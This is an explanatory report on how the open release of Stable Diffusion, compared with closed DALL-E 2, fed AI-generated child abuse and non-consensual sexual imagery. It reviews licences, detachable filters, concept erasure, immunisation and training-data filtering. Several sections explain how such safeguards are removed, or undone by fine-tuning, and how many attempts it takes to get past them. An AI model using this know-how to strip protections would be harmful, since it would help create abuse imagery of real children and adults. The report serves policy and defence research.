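# Openly Released Image Generators and Sexual Abuse Imagery: What the Case Shows About Releasing More Dangerous AI

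## Image generators and the two ways they were released in 2022

An image generator is an AI system that produces a picture from a written description. In August 2022, Stability AI released one, Stable Diffusion, as a file that anyone could download, alter and run on their own computer. Within months, online communities had formed around altered copies that made sexual images of real people without their consent, and some users made sexual images of children. OpenAI had released a comparable generator, DALL-E 2, that April, but ran it only on its own servers. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

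In their 2022 essay *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew treated this contrast as a warning about what could follow if developers published, or rivals copied, more dangerous systems. Whether the warning applies to AI that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons depends a good deal on the details of the image case.

In this report, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means any sexually explicit depiction of a child, whether photographed or computer-generated. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) includes both images created entirely by AI and photographs of real children edited with AI. The term non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) often covers leaked private photographs as well, but here it means only sexual images of real adults generated without their consent. *The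 Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) explains why the two need separate treatment. Police can build databases of known CSAM because it is illegal regardless of consent, but whether a sexual image of an adult is NCII depends on consent, which can't be determined from the image alone.

### Why a generated image does harm

Many of these images show a real person. That person may be a child who had never been abused before and whose parents posted an ordinary photograph online. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey by the child-protection organisation Thorn in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised fake nudes as harmful to the person shown. Victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image. For adults, Ding and Suresh add lost money, damaged reputations and broken relationships, and they note that victims often withdraw from online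 life. Casper and colleagues recount that after a fake sexual video of one journalist spread, she received death threats, strangers circulated her home address, and she stopped writing for months.

Much of the imagery that Ding and Suresh describe is visibly fake or labelled as fake, yet it still harms people. One study they cite found that labelling such videos as fictional did not make the public think them less wrong. Watermarks and detection software, the usual remedies for faked political footage, protect viewers from being deceived but do little for the person depicted.

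Survivors of earlier abuse are harmed in a different way. Offenders have used AI to make new images of children whose abuse was recorded years ago, including children who have long been safe. Watchdogs find known abuse images by their hashes (digital fingerprints computed from the files), but a newly generated image has no hash on record.

Blackmailers can also use fabricated images, so they no longer need to obtain a real one. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite figures from Thorn and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children on reports of financial sexual extortion of minors. Among the reports where analysts could identify the tactics, 11% involved threats with fabricated sexual imagery. Researchers have linked sexual extortion in general to self-harm and suicide.

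Realistic fakes also slow down police, who have to work out whether the child in an abuse image exists and is in danger now, and this leaves them less time to help real children. Technology companies do not always state in the reports they send in whether AI was involved, which makes the work harder.

A few writers have asked whether synthetic images might instead reduce harm by giving people with a sexual interest in children an outlet that involves no child. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace the argument to a philosophical paper by Moen and Sterri (2018), which predates image generators like Stable Diffusion. The argument is that material made without any real child may not be harmful in itself, and that access to it might prevent some offences. Some population studies have found lower rates of sexual offending where pornography became easier to get, though these were natural experiments and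 hard to interpret.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that the premise has failed, since real children appear both in the data behind some generators and in the images people make with them. They also reject the comparison with supervised drug treatment, because a clinic controls the dose, whereas people use these generators privately and without limit, often among online communities that encourage them. They also cite survey evidence that heavier users of CSAM are more likely to seek contact with children. This is their weakest point because, like the population studies on the other side, it relies on a correlation that does not show which way the influence runs. Their reply does not depend on it, however, because the images harm recognisable children and take up investigators' time whatever their effect on the viewer. They leave room for research on some tightly controlled material that neither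 depicts real children nor derives from images of them, which is very different from what people now make with downloaded generators.

### What abusers used before 2022

Sexual fakes of real people are much older than text-to-image systems. Photo-editing software let a skilled and patient user put one person's face on another's body, and from 2017 freely available face-swapping programs automated much of the work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions an automated service on Telegram that had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.

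How much changed in 2022 is partly in dispute. Casper and colleagues held that every earlier method required a large amount of material on the victim, or of time, or of skill. This looks overstated. A service that turned out 100,000 images cannot have asked much of its users, and Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 programs, built on the older face-swapping models, with which people of no technical ability can make a fake nude in minutes. (Their count dates from 2025, so it does not tell how many were in use three years earlier.)

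There is better evidence that the new generators produced more realistic and varied images. Kamachee and colleagues describe earlier generators as unstable, poor at complicated scenes and prone to visible flaws. Face-swapping could alter an existing picture or video but could not create a new one. From 2022, users could describe a scene in words and get a nearly photographic image of it in seconds. Ding and Suresh attribute the difference partly to data, since the image collection used for Stable Diffusion was 28,000 times larger than one used for the most popular face-swapping program.

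### How the new generators work

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are both diffusion models. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, bringing the picture closer to the user's description until the image is clear. It has learned which shapes, colours and textures go with which words from an enormous number of captioned pictures.

Stable Diffusion's weights, the very long list of numbers that store what the model has learned, fit in a file of a few gigabytes. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, a fact sheet from CompVis, the research group behind the model, estimates that producing them took about 150,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips. A home computer with a good graphics card could run them, so anyone who downloaded the file could use the model without repeating that computation.

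Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a small set of new examples, at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Some methods update the whole model. Others leave it unchanged and add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that pushes the output towards a certain style, object or face. Many uses are innocent, such as teaching a model to draw in the style of a particular comic. But people can also teach it the likeness of a real person and share the resulting variant with others who have never trained a model.

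An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever its licence permits. In a closed service, the weights stay on the operator's computers, and users send requests and receive images.

### DALL-E 2, April 2022

OpenAI expanded access in stages, starting with a limited group of trusted users in April. In May it started admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, and in July it opened a wider trial. Applicants had to register and explain what they wanted the system for. Before release, OpenAI had also asked outside testers to look for ways to misuse it.

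Its safeguards, meaning measures to stop people using the model for prohibited purposes, began with the training data. OpenAI built software to recognise sexual and violent images and removed what it found from a collection of several hundred million images. It deliberately set the threshold low so that the filter would miss as little as possible, and lost about 5% of the collection, most of it harmless. The company reasoned that it could always teach a model something later, whereas making a model forget is much harder. This reasoning is sound for a closed service but less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can teach it what the filter removed.

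A second set of safeguards applied while people used the service. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company screened written requests and uploaded pictures, filtered the finished images, used technical measures against photorealistic faces of real people, and used software and staff to monitor for misuse. Jang (2022) reported in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images by 18 May. The company's checks had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers had confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations and closed the accounts responsible. Even if users had downloaded every image, that would be at most about 1,500 flags and 450 confirmed violations. These figures call for some caution because OpenAI had chosen these early users for their trustworthiness, and nobody can count the violations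 the checks missed.

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI had also planned to restrict access, limiting downloads to people who signed up and gave a reason. According to Casper and colleagues, this hardly mattered because someone leaked the weights a few days before the official release on 22 August. A week after that release, the programmer Simon Willison explained how it differed from OpenAI's approach in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). "They released the whole thing," he wrote, and anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it.

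Stability AI relied on a licence and a filter, and told users in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that ethical and legal use was their responsibility. The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), prohibits breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors, and harassing others, but does not mention sexual images of adults. The model card lists sexual content without the consent of "the people who might see it" as a possible misuse, but covers the person shown only in a separate entry on impersonation. The developers had taken this passage from another model's card. The licensor also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this is of little use against a copy on somebody's own computer.

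The filter was a separate piece of software that checked finished pictures and held back unwanted ones. Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust it, and anyone who downloaded the package could switch it off. The model had learned from sexual images, as its developers acknowledged in the model card. They also wrote there that the model was not fit for use in products without further safety mechanisms. They intended it for research only, but Stability AI's release allowed commercial use. Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the company had tested whether the model could produce NCII.

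### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. More people can get the model, because limits on who may download it are hard to enforce. Users can customise it far more deeply. They can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone, which matters to hospitals and banks. The developer cannot withdraw it after release. And the developer has little chance to monitor or moderate its use, except where users rent the model from a company that agrees to monitor them.

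Customisation explains more of the abuse than broad access does. By late September 2022 OpenAI had dropped its waiting period for DALL-E 2, so a very large public could use that model too, and no comparable wave of abuse followed. Early misuse of Stable Diffusion fell mostly on celebrities, whom the base model could already depict. Kamachee and colleagues date the change to the autumn of 2022, when new fine-tuning methods needed only a handful of photographs, so users could target almost anyone with pictures online. Kapoor and colleagues add that once one capable person has made and shared a variant, people with no expertise can use it. Some closed services also sell fine-tuning, but the operator sets the terms and runs the model on its own machines.

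The lack of monitoring is nearly as important, and it results from people running the model on their own computers. Someone who kept trying to get sexual images out of DALL-E 2 risked losing their account, while someone using Stable Diffusion at home had no account to lose and could keep trying until it worked.

Developers can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so its other properties are permanent. OpenAI shut off developers' access to DALL-E 2 on 12 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, as part of its usual retirement of old models. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford researchers had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, stayed on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models for download. The company Runway removed it in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator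 training source, researchers say*. People had been downloading it for about two years by then, and the removal did not affect the copies they already had.

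## What it means to remove a safeguard from a released model

Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe image generators now circulating online as "stripped of guardrails". The phrase can cover four different acts. A user can ignore the model's licence, detach a filter that came with it, undo a suppression that the developer trained into the weights, or add a capability the model never had. These acts take very different amounts of work and bear differently on whether developers could release a more dangerous model safely, so an argument that treats evidence about one as evidence about another will be unsound.

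### Four events under one name

Ignoring a licence means using a model for a purpose its terms forbid, without changing the software. People who made sexual images of children with Stable Diffusion plainly broke its licence. It is less clear whether people who made NCII did, since a complaint would have to rest on the ban on harassment. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, set licences aside when they assess the risks of open release. Developers can hardly trace breaches once anyone can download the model, and the terms will not deter a person who means to do serious harm.

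A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the finished picture. Removing it means running the model without it, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The filter that came with Stable Diffusion is the standard example.

A suppression is a change the developer makes to a model's weights after the main training so that the model no longer depicts something it had learned to depict. Undoing it means changing the weights again until the ability returns. Most examples come from research in which people suppressed an artist's style, a celebrity's face or sexual content in a copy of Stable Diffusion and then saw it return.

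Adding an ability means training a model to produce something it could not produce at any stage of its development. For example, someone might teach a generator a private person's face, or teach sexual content to a model whose developer had left such images out of the training data. Seger and colleagues point out that this is harder than removing a filter, because it takes suitable training images, computing power and some expertise.

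These definitions depend on what counts as having an ability. A reasonable test is whether someone running the unaltered weights can produce the image by describing it. Some cases will be borderline. Kamachee and colleagues report that Civitai, a site for sharing altered models, hosts thousands of adapters that specialise video generators for sexual content or make them produce it more consistently. If the base model could already produce such content badly, the adapter improved an existing ability, and whether that counts as adding one is a matter of degree.

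Evading a safeguard is different from removing it. A user who finds a wording that gets past a filter leaves the filter in place, and users of closed services can also evade filters this way.

### The Stable Diffusion filter

Seger and colleagues explain that Stable Diffusion's filter was a separate process in the software that ran the model and did not change the model's behavior. People who switched the filter off therefore saw images the model was already producing.

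The filter's failure is weak evidence about safeguards in general. Besides the licence and the filter, Kamachee and colleagues list only a user agreement and a period of beta testing as safeguards, and none of the four changed the weights. So the episode shows that a detachable filter can't restrain someone who has the files, which was predictable. It doesn't show how well a safeguard inside the weights would have worked, because Stability AI hadn't put one there.

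Filters can still be useful. One that comes with an open-weight model can spare ordinary users from pictures they did not want. Users of DALL-E 2 could not remove OpenAI's filters, because those ran on the company's own computers.

### Suppressing a concept after training

Retraining a large image generator from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a single concept from a finished model. They call this concept erasure or unlearning. Some methods fine-tune the model until it responds to the concept's name as if it had been given no description. Others calculate a direct change to the parts that connect words with visual features, or retrain only the weights that matter most for the concept.

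"Erasure" is often too strong a word. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy what it knows about it. Steering leaves the knowledge in the weights and removes only the usual way of reaching it. If a method destroyed the knowledge, restoring it would take as much work as teaching it to a model that had never had it, so undoing the erasure would differ little in practice from adding a new ability.

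Most methods fall well short of that. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested seven of them on two versions of Stable Diffusion. In one experiment they erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities, as someone might do without meaning to undo the erasure. With one widely used method, recognition software identified the erased celebrities in 14% of test images before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. With another, the figure rose from zero to 69%.

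The figure for one method, known as UCE, rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%. Its figure was also stable in the experiment on depictions of violence, self-harm, hate and harassment, but that was because the method had left most of the content in place. Software flagged 65% of the images from the UCE model before any fine-tuning and 67% after it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified mathematical model. Fine-tuning changes the weights in certain directions. If those directions overlap at all with the ones the developer used to suppress the concept, some of the concept comes back, even when the new training pictures are unrelated to it.

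Deliberate attempts to restore an erased concept work faster. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), researchers used six methods to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion, then trained it back in. Their own new method kept the style out of 99% of test images before this fine-tuning and out of none after 100 steps. Four other methods fell to between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only the sixth held up reasonably well, falling from 92% to 72.5%. The researchers remark that easy restoration may be useful if a developer later wants the concept back, which is fair if the developer keeps the weights but alarming if it publishes them. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports an attack that reversed leading methods, and proposes a replacement that resists it better.

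Some concept erasures survive fine-tuning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) tested four older erasure methods on two concepts, Van Gogh's style and golf balls. Of the eight erasures, four survived fine-tuning on up to 500 images, three did not, and one had never worked. Whether an erasure lasts seems to depend a good deal on the concept as well as the method, so a good result for a painter's style is poor evidence that sexual content would stay erased.

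Stronger suppression also has a price. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, proved a lower limit on the damage that thorough erasure does to related concepts, under assumptions about the model that they checked by experiment:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here γ bounds how much the erasure disturbs the model's internal activity when it generates other things. The overlap κ is the share of the erased concept's region of internal activity that other concepts also occupy. The leakage ε is the highest chance that any description still produces the erased concept, and L measures how strongly the pictures respond to changes in internal activity. If the overlap is above zero and the leakage is zero, some damage is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues estimated an overlap of 0.89 for dogs, which share most of their features with puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for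 castles.

In a comparison of thirteen erasure methods, none combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbouring concepts. The most thorough method cut the model's ability to draw related things by more than three-quarters. A gentler one preserved about 85% of that ability, but indirect descriptions still brought back the erased object about a quarter of the time. The study dealt with objects, and it tested what users can get through descriptions, not fine-tuning. It did not measure how far sexual images overlap with ordinary pictures of people, though a small overlap would be surprising. A developer who wanted to suppress sexual content thoroughly should therefore expect the model to lose some of its ability to draw people well.

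### Methods that resist fine-tuning

Since about 2024, researchers have tried to build suppressions that survive fine-tuning, often calling this immunisation. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) describes the aim as a model that is harder to fine-tune on harmful content but not on other content. Researchers typically test this by fine-tuning a treated and an untreated copy for the same number of steps and comparing the pictures they generate.

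One early approach is to make the generator worse for anyone who restores an erased concept. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning could still undo earlier methods designed to withstand hostile users, and proposes a model in which relearning the erased concept also destroys related harmless ones. Aladawi and colleagues object that this method does not distinguish malicious users from legitimate ones whose projects are close to the erased concept.

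*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) argues that suppression tends to fail because training a model to draw a concept badly can leave the concept intact in its inner layers, from which later training can recover it. Its method, also called GIFT, therefore targets both the model's output and its inner layers. It trains the model to make large errors on harmful images and pushes the internal activity those images produce towards random noise. It alternates this with training on harmless images to preserve the model's other abilities.

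For sexual content, the researchers used half of a set of 40 images of adults to protect a copy of Stable Diffusion and the other half to attack it, and showed the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps of fine-tuning. The protected model still produced noise or failed pictures, but it could learn harmless subjects. An older erasure method failed quickly, and an older immunisation method resisted the attack only by damaging the model's ability to learn anything.

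Kamachee and colleagues summarise this as resistance to "up to 2,500 steps". That figure is the last checkpoint shown, not the point at which the protection broke, so the true limit could be much higher. The limit was lower for artists' styles. GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely only until about step 600, after which the model began to reproduce the training pictures, though it still could not apply the style to a new subject.

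A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a few examples. Training for 2,500 steps takes little time or money; Abdalla and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single data-centre graphics card. Still, the figure suggests that a person with a couple of dozen images, following roughly the tested procedure, would make no progress for at least that many steps, and many casual users would probably give up.

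GIFT offers much less assurance against someone with more images, more patience or a different procedure. Abdalla and colleagues also tried a second form of fine-tuning, an adapter, and GIFT resisted that too. But they protected against only one concept at a time, in one old model, and they state that the method does not guarantee full immunity. It also needs a representative set of harmful images to train against. This is a serious obstacle for CSAM, because possessing such images is a crime in most countries. A developer would have to rely on suppressing adult sexual content instead.

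Step counts also don't measure the effect of sharing, since anyone who removes the safeguard can pass on the altered model. A suppression that resists removal means more work for the first person who succeeds, but how much it hinders everyone else depends on how easily the altered copy spreads.

When Abdalla and colleagues trained the protected model for another 1,000 steps on a harmless subject, its resistance to sexual content increased. This is odd, since Suriyakumar and colleagues had found that harmless training weakened older suppressions. Abdalla and colleagues do not explain the effect, which deserves a follow-up.

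Results from 2026 give more reason for caution. Aladawi and colleagues added a hardening step to models that had already had concepts erased. The step kept one model from recovering Van Gogh's style during the test. Models still regained the ability to generate golf balls. In the best case this took about four times as much fine-tuning as without the step, and with one of the older erasure methods the step caused no delay.

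*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most rigorous test so far. It covered four immunisation methods on image generators and image-recognition models. The protection weakened substantially, and sometimes vanished, when the attacker departed from the set-up the defender had assumed. Adjusting the defence to expect a particular departure did not restore the protection. The image-generation tests used artists' styles, not sexual content, and the study did not test GIFT, which may do better because it relies less than some of its rivals on rehearsing a specific attack. But GIFT's good results come from its own developers, under conditions close to those they designed it for, and the other methods had similarly good results before Li and colleagues tested them.

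On this evidence, suppressing a capability in a model's weights creates a real obstacle, unlike a detachable filter, but a developer could not responsibly rely on that suppression to stop a determined person.

### Hard cases

If a developer releases a model with no safeguards, a user who makes prohibited images with it has not removed any. Some developers may have done this. Kamachee and colleagues read the public documentation for ten popular families of open-weight video generators, looking for five measures: filtering of the training data, suppression or similar protection after training, tests of sexual capabilities, release in stages, and licence terms on NCII. For three of the ten, they found no mention of any of these measures. None of the ten mentioned suppression after training or tests of what the model could do once somebody had fine-tuned it. Developers may have taken measures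 they didn't document, and the search covered only documents in English, but only one developer replied when asked for details. Abuse of a model released without safeguards is evidence that developers leave safeguards out, not that safeguards break. The first Stable Diffusion comes close to this case, because its licence and filter were the only obstacles to misuse.

Customers of a closed service that sells fine-tuning supply the training examples, so in principle they can also undo a suppression or add an ability, even though they never hold the weights. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a study of language models, tests one protective method for both settings and cautions that stronger fine-tuning can still overcome it. The operator of a closed service can still intervene, however. Seger and colleagues note that it can inspect the examples before training on them. It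 can also keep its filters running on the variant's output, and it can delete the variant. These options help only if the operator checks for misuse, but a developer who has published the weights does not have them.

A variant that adds only one person's likeness is the hardest case to classify, and among the most common. If the base model could not already depict the person, the variant adds an ability, which need not involve anything sexual. People make such variants to put themselves into a fantasy painting. But the same file is also all that someone needs to make NCII of that person, provided the base model can already produce nudity. With the first Stable Diffusion, a user who made sexual images of a private person this way had both detached a filter and added an ability, while a user who targeted a celebrity the model could already depict only had to detach the filter.

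Whether a likeness variant removes a safeguard therefore depends on which model it modifies. A developer can try to suppress a list of famous faces, though experiments by Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that many would return once somebody fine-tuned the model on other people. It can't suppress the face of a schoolteacher or a neighbour whom the model has never seen. The sexual content is the part of the combination that a developer can address before release.

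## Leaving sexual content out of the training data

The most direct way for a developer to address sexual content is to filter it out of the training data, so that the model never learns to produce it. Users should then have no hidden ability to recover, as they might if the developer had only suppressed it after training. OpenAI took this approach with DALL-E 2, but the first Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a web collection that contained a good deal of pornography and, as a researcher showed sixteen months after the models' release, images of child sexual abuse.

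### What LAION-5B contained

In March 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, an index of about 5.8 billion images on the public web. The index holds links and captions, so developers who train on it download the images from the original websites. LAION screened the entries for CSAM with its own software and lists of keywords. It also scored each entry for how likely the image was to be sexual, but left developers to decide how to use the scores.

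*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared part of the index with databases of known abuse images. The researchers matched hashes instead of viewing the material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, as Thiel's employer, the Stanford Internet Observatory, explained in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Some of the images came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts validated 1,008.

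These figures are a minimum. Thiel examined about 32 million entries, or roughly one in 180 of the dataset, according to The Register's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image Generators* (2023). Thiel started with the entries most likely to be illegal, so multiplying the result by 180 would not give the true total. Hash matching finds only images that a watchdog has already recorded, though Thiel also used other software to look for new ones. In an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023), Thiel said that about 30% of the links checked were dead and expected abuse images to disappear faster than others. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what the study had found.

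LAION withdrew the index when the study came out and published a cleaned version eight months later. LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links after comparing the index with over 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM online, as well as hashes from Thiel. LAION called this number an upper bound and said it refuted claims of many thousands. LAION's claim is too strong, because the count covers only images that the two watchdogs knew about by July 2024. LAION also argued that more than half of the links had probably stopped working by the time of Thiel's study. Dead links matter to someone downloading the pictures today, but a link that was dead in late 2023 may well have worked in 2022, when developers were collecting pictures for Stable Diffusion. The 2,236 links are a little over twice the 1,008 that experts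 had validated, which fits Thiel's guess.

Deleting only the illegal entries from LAION's index would have exposed them, because anyone could have compared the old and new versions to find the links to abuse images. LAION instead deleted about 65 million entries to hide the illegal ones among harmless ones. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million, including most of the sexual content. ABC News reported that Thiel commended the improvements.

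A couple of thousand abuse images among 5.8 billion probably had little effect on Stable Diffusion. Thiel's study, as quoted by 404 Media, concluded that the images likely had some influence, particularly where the same victim appeared repeatedly, but not necessarily a drastic one. An image generator can combine things it has learned separately, and the early models could produce abuse images because they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. A developer who removes every known abuse image has met a legal and moral duty, but the model may still be able to produce new ones. To prevent that, the developer has to remove either the pornography or the photographs of children. To prevent NCII, the developer has to remove the sexual images, because a general-purpose generator can hardly do without pictures of adults.

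LAION-5B was also used for models that are not open-weight. Google confirmed that it had trained the first version of its Imagen generator on LAION data, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem to varying degrees and noted that the study was possible only because LAION had published its index.

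### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

In November 2022, soon after the first release, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2.0. It had trained this model on a different selection from LAION-5B, using LAION's scores to remove adult content. In July 2023 it published a third generation, SDXL, without disclosing how it had treated sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues used this sequence as a natural experiment. For each generation, they counted the variants on Civitai tagged for sexual content and the results of three searches there for sexual images.

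| Generation | Sexual content in training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per 100 others | Other variants (approximate) | Search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (August to October 2022) | Included | 37,075 | 49 | 76,000 | Over 179,000 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | Filtered | 186 | 20 | 930 | 128 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 | 28,000 | Over 300,000 |

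The figures in the column of other variants are the study's counts divided by its ratios. Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search, so the two large totals in the last column are minimums.

The drop from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 largely reflects a drop in variants of every kind. People made about 80 times fewer non-sexual variants of 2.x than of 1.x, and sexual variants became about two and a half times rarer relative to non-sexual ones. If the filter had affected only people interested in sexual images, it would explain the two-and-a-half-fold change but not the 80-fold one.

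Leaving out sexual content may also have left everyone else with fewer variants of 2.x to build on, because people who wanted sexual images did much of the work of altering these models. Kamachee and colleagues found a forum user who said people had abandoned 2.x "because it can not generate any NSFW content" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual material). But another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles. A generator that draws celebrities badly is less useful for making NCII of them, even if it can draw nudity. Stability AI had also changed the part of the model that interprets descriptions and raised the resolution. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that design changes and users' tastes may account for some of the difference.

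Users took up SDXL in large numbers, which helps to rule out the alternative explanation that they were simply attached to the first generation and would have ignored any successor. The evidence would be stronger if Stability AI had disclosed SDXL's training data. Kamachee and colleagues think the company went back to training on sexual content after the backlash against 2.0, but they infer this partly from how people used SDXL, so that usage can't also serve as independent proof that filtering makes the difference.

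A more serious limitation is that Stable Diffusion 1.x remained available. Someone who found 2.0 useless for sexual images could keep using the older model, which was free and already had thousands of variants. The counts therefore show that people who wanted sexual content avoided the filtered model, but not that anyone made fewer abusive images because of it, and total abuse could have risen throughout. The better test of the policy, which nobody can run now, would have been for Stability AI to filter its first release, when users had no comparable open-weight model to fall back on.

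The counts also cover sexual content in general. Kamachee and colleagues did not search for NCII itself, for legal and ethical reasons. They note that some variants specialise in cartoon characters.

A developer's report that it filtered its training data does not guarantee that people won't use the model to make sexual content. Alibaba stated in a technical report that it had scored and filtered all the training data for one of its open-weight video generators. Kamachee and colleagues nonetheless found that this model family accounted for 62% of search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of results for other video models. Alibaba gave no details of the filter and did not answer the researchers' questions, so it is unclear whether the filter was weak or users later trained the model to produce sexual content.

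### What a filter does against someone who keeps trying

Usage counts reflect what most people found convenient. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, instead studied how much a filter hinders a person determined to get round it. They removed only images of children from the training data, partly because Thorn and another non-profit, All Tech Is Human, had recommended removing children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google had pledged to follow the non-profits' recommendations. Creţu and colleagues also thought "a person under 18" easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". An earlier research team had removed every picture of a person. This solves the problem, but the resulting model could not draw people at all, a limitation few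 developers would accept.

The filter first has to find the pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automatic detectors on two hand-labelled sets of pictures. Some detectors estimated age from faces, some answered questions about the picture, and others used only the caption. The best combination of detectors found 93.9% of the pictures with children in one set, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without any. In a collection of two billion images, missing 6% of those with children would leave millions in place. The most accurate detector for the second set was too slow, since it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to process the full collection one picture at a time, so the researchers chose one that found 87%.

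They then trained image generators from scratch on two collections of pictures with faces, one of 2.3 million and the other of 34 million, using the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.x. For each collection, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on those left after filtering, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The filter removed about 27% of each collection but left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller one and 519,000 in the larger.

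Testing such models on CSAM would be illegal as well as wrong. The researchers instead had them generate images of children wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in, because this also requires a model to combine a child with something that changes the child's appearance. Human raters recorded how confident they were that each picture showed a child with glasses, and how old the child seemed.

### Counting attempts

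Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The difficulty is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the level of certainty the user wants. The study sets α at 0.95.

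Some invented values of r illustrate this. If half of all attempts succeed (r = 0.5), four attempts give a 93.75% chance of at least one success and five give 96.9%, so n is 5. If one in ten succeeds, n is 29, and if one in a hundred succeeds, n is 299. For small r, n is close to 3 divided by r. A filter that makes success ten times rarer therefore means the user needs about ten times as many attempts, which is only a nuisance when each picture takes a few seconds. At ten seconds a picture, 299 attempts take about 50 minutes.

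For this reason the researchers also count time. A model is secure against a given method if

t₁ + t₂ × n ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and t_max is a period so long that the user would give up, such as 20 years. The operator of a closed service that does not sell fine-tuning can concentrate on making n very large, and can also close the account of someone who has failed 200 times. A developer who publishes the weights has to make t₁ large as well. Ideally, restoring the missing ability would take about as much work as retraining the model from scratch.

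The filtered models fell far short of both standards. Without altering the weights, a user needed 12 attempts with the model trained on the smaller collection and 9 with the other. Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of a little over one in five. When software automatically revised the descriptions, the numbers fell to 9 and 7. The model trained on more data was easier to misuse, and commercial models are trained on far more data than either.

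Fine-tuning on a modest number of ordinary pictures of children, which took minutes, removed most of the protection from filtering. One filtered model then needed only one more attempt than its unfiltered version, and the other needed no more. When the researchers trained the models on the faces of particular children, they found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered versions. That test used only three child actors and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

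A better detector would help against people who only type descriptions, but probably not against those who fine-tune. To simulate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues tested an original Stable Diffusion model on a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained. No description they tried produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight models.

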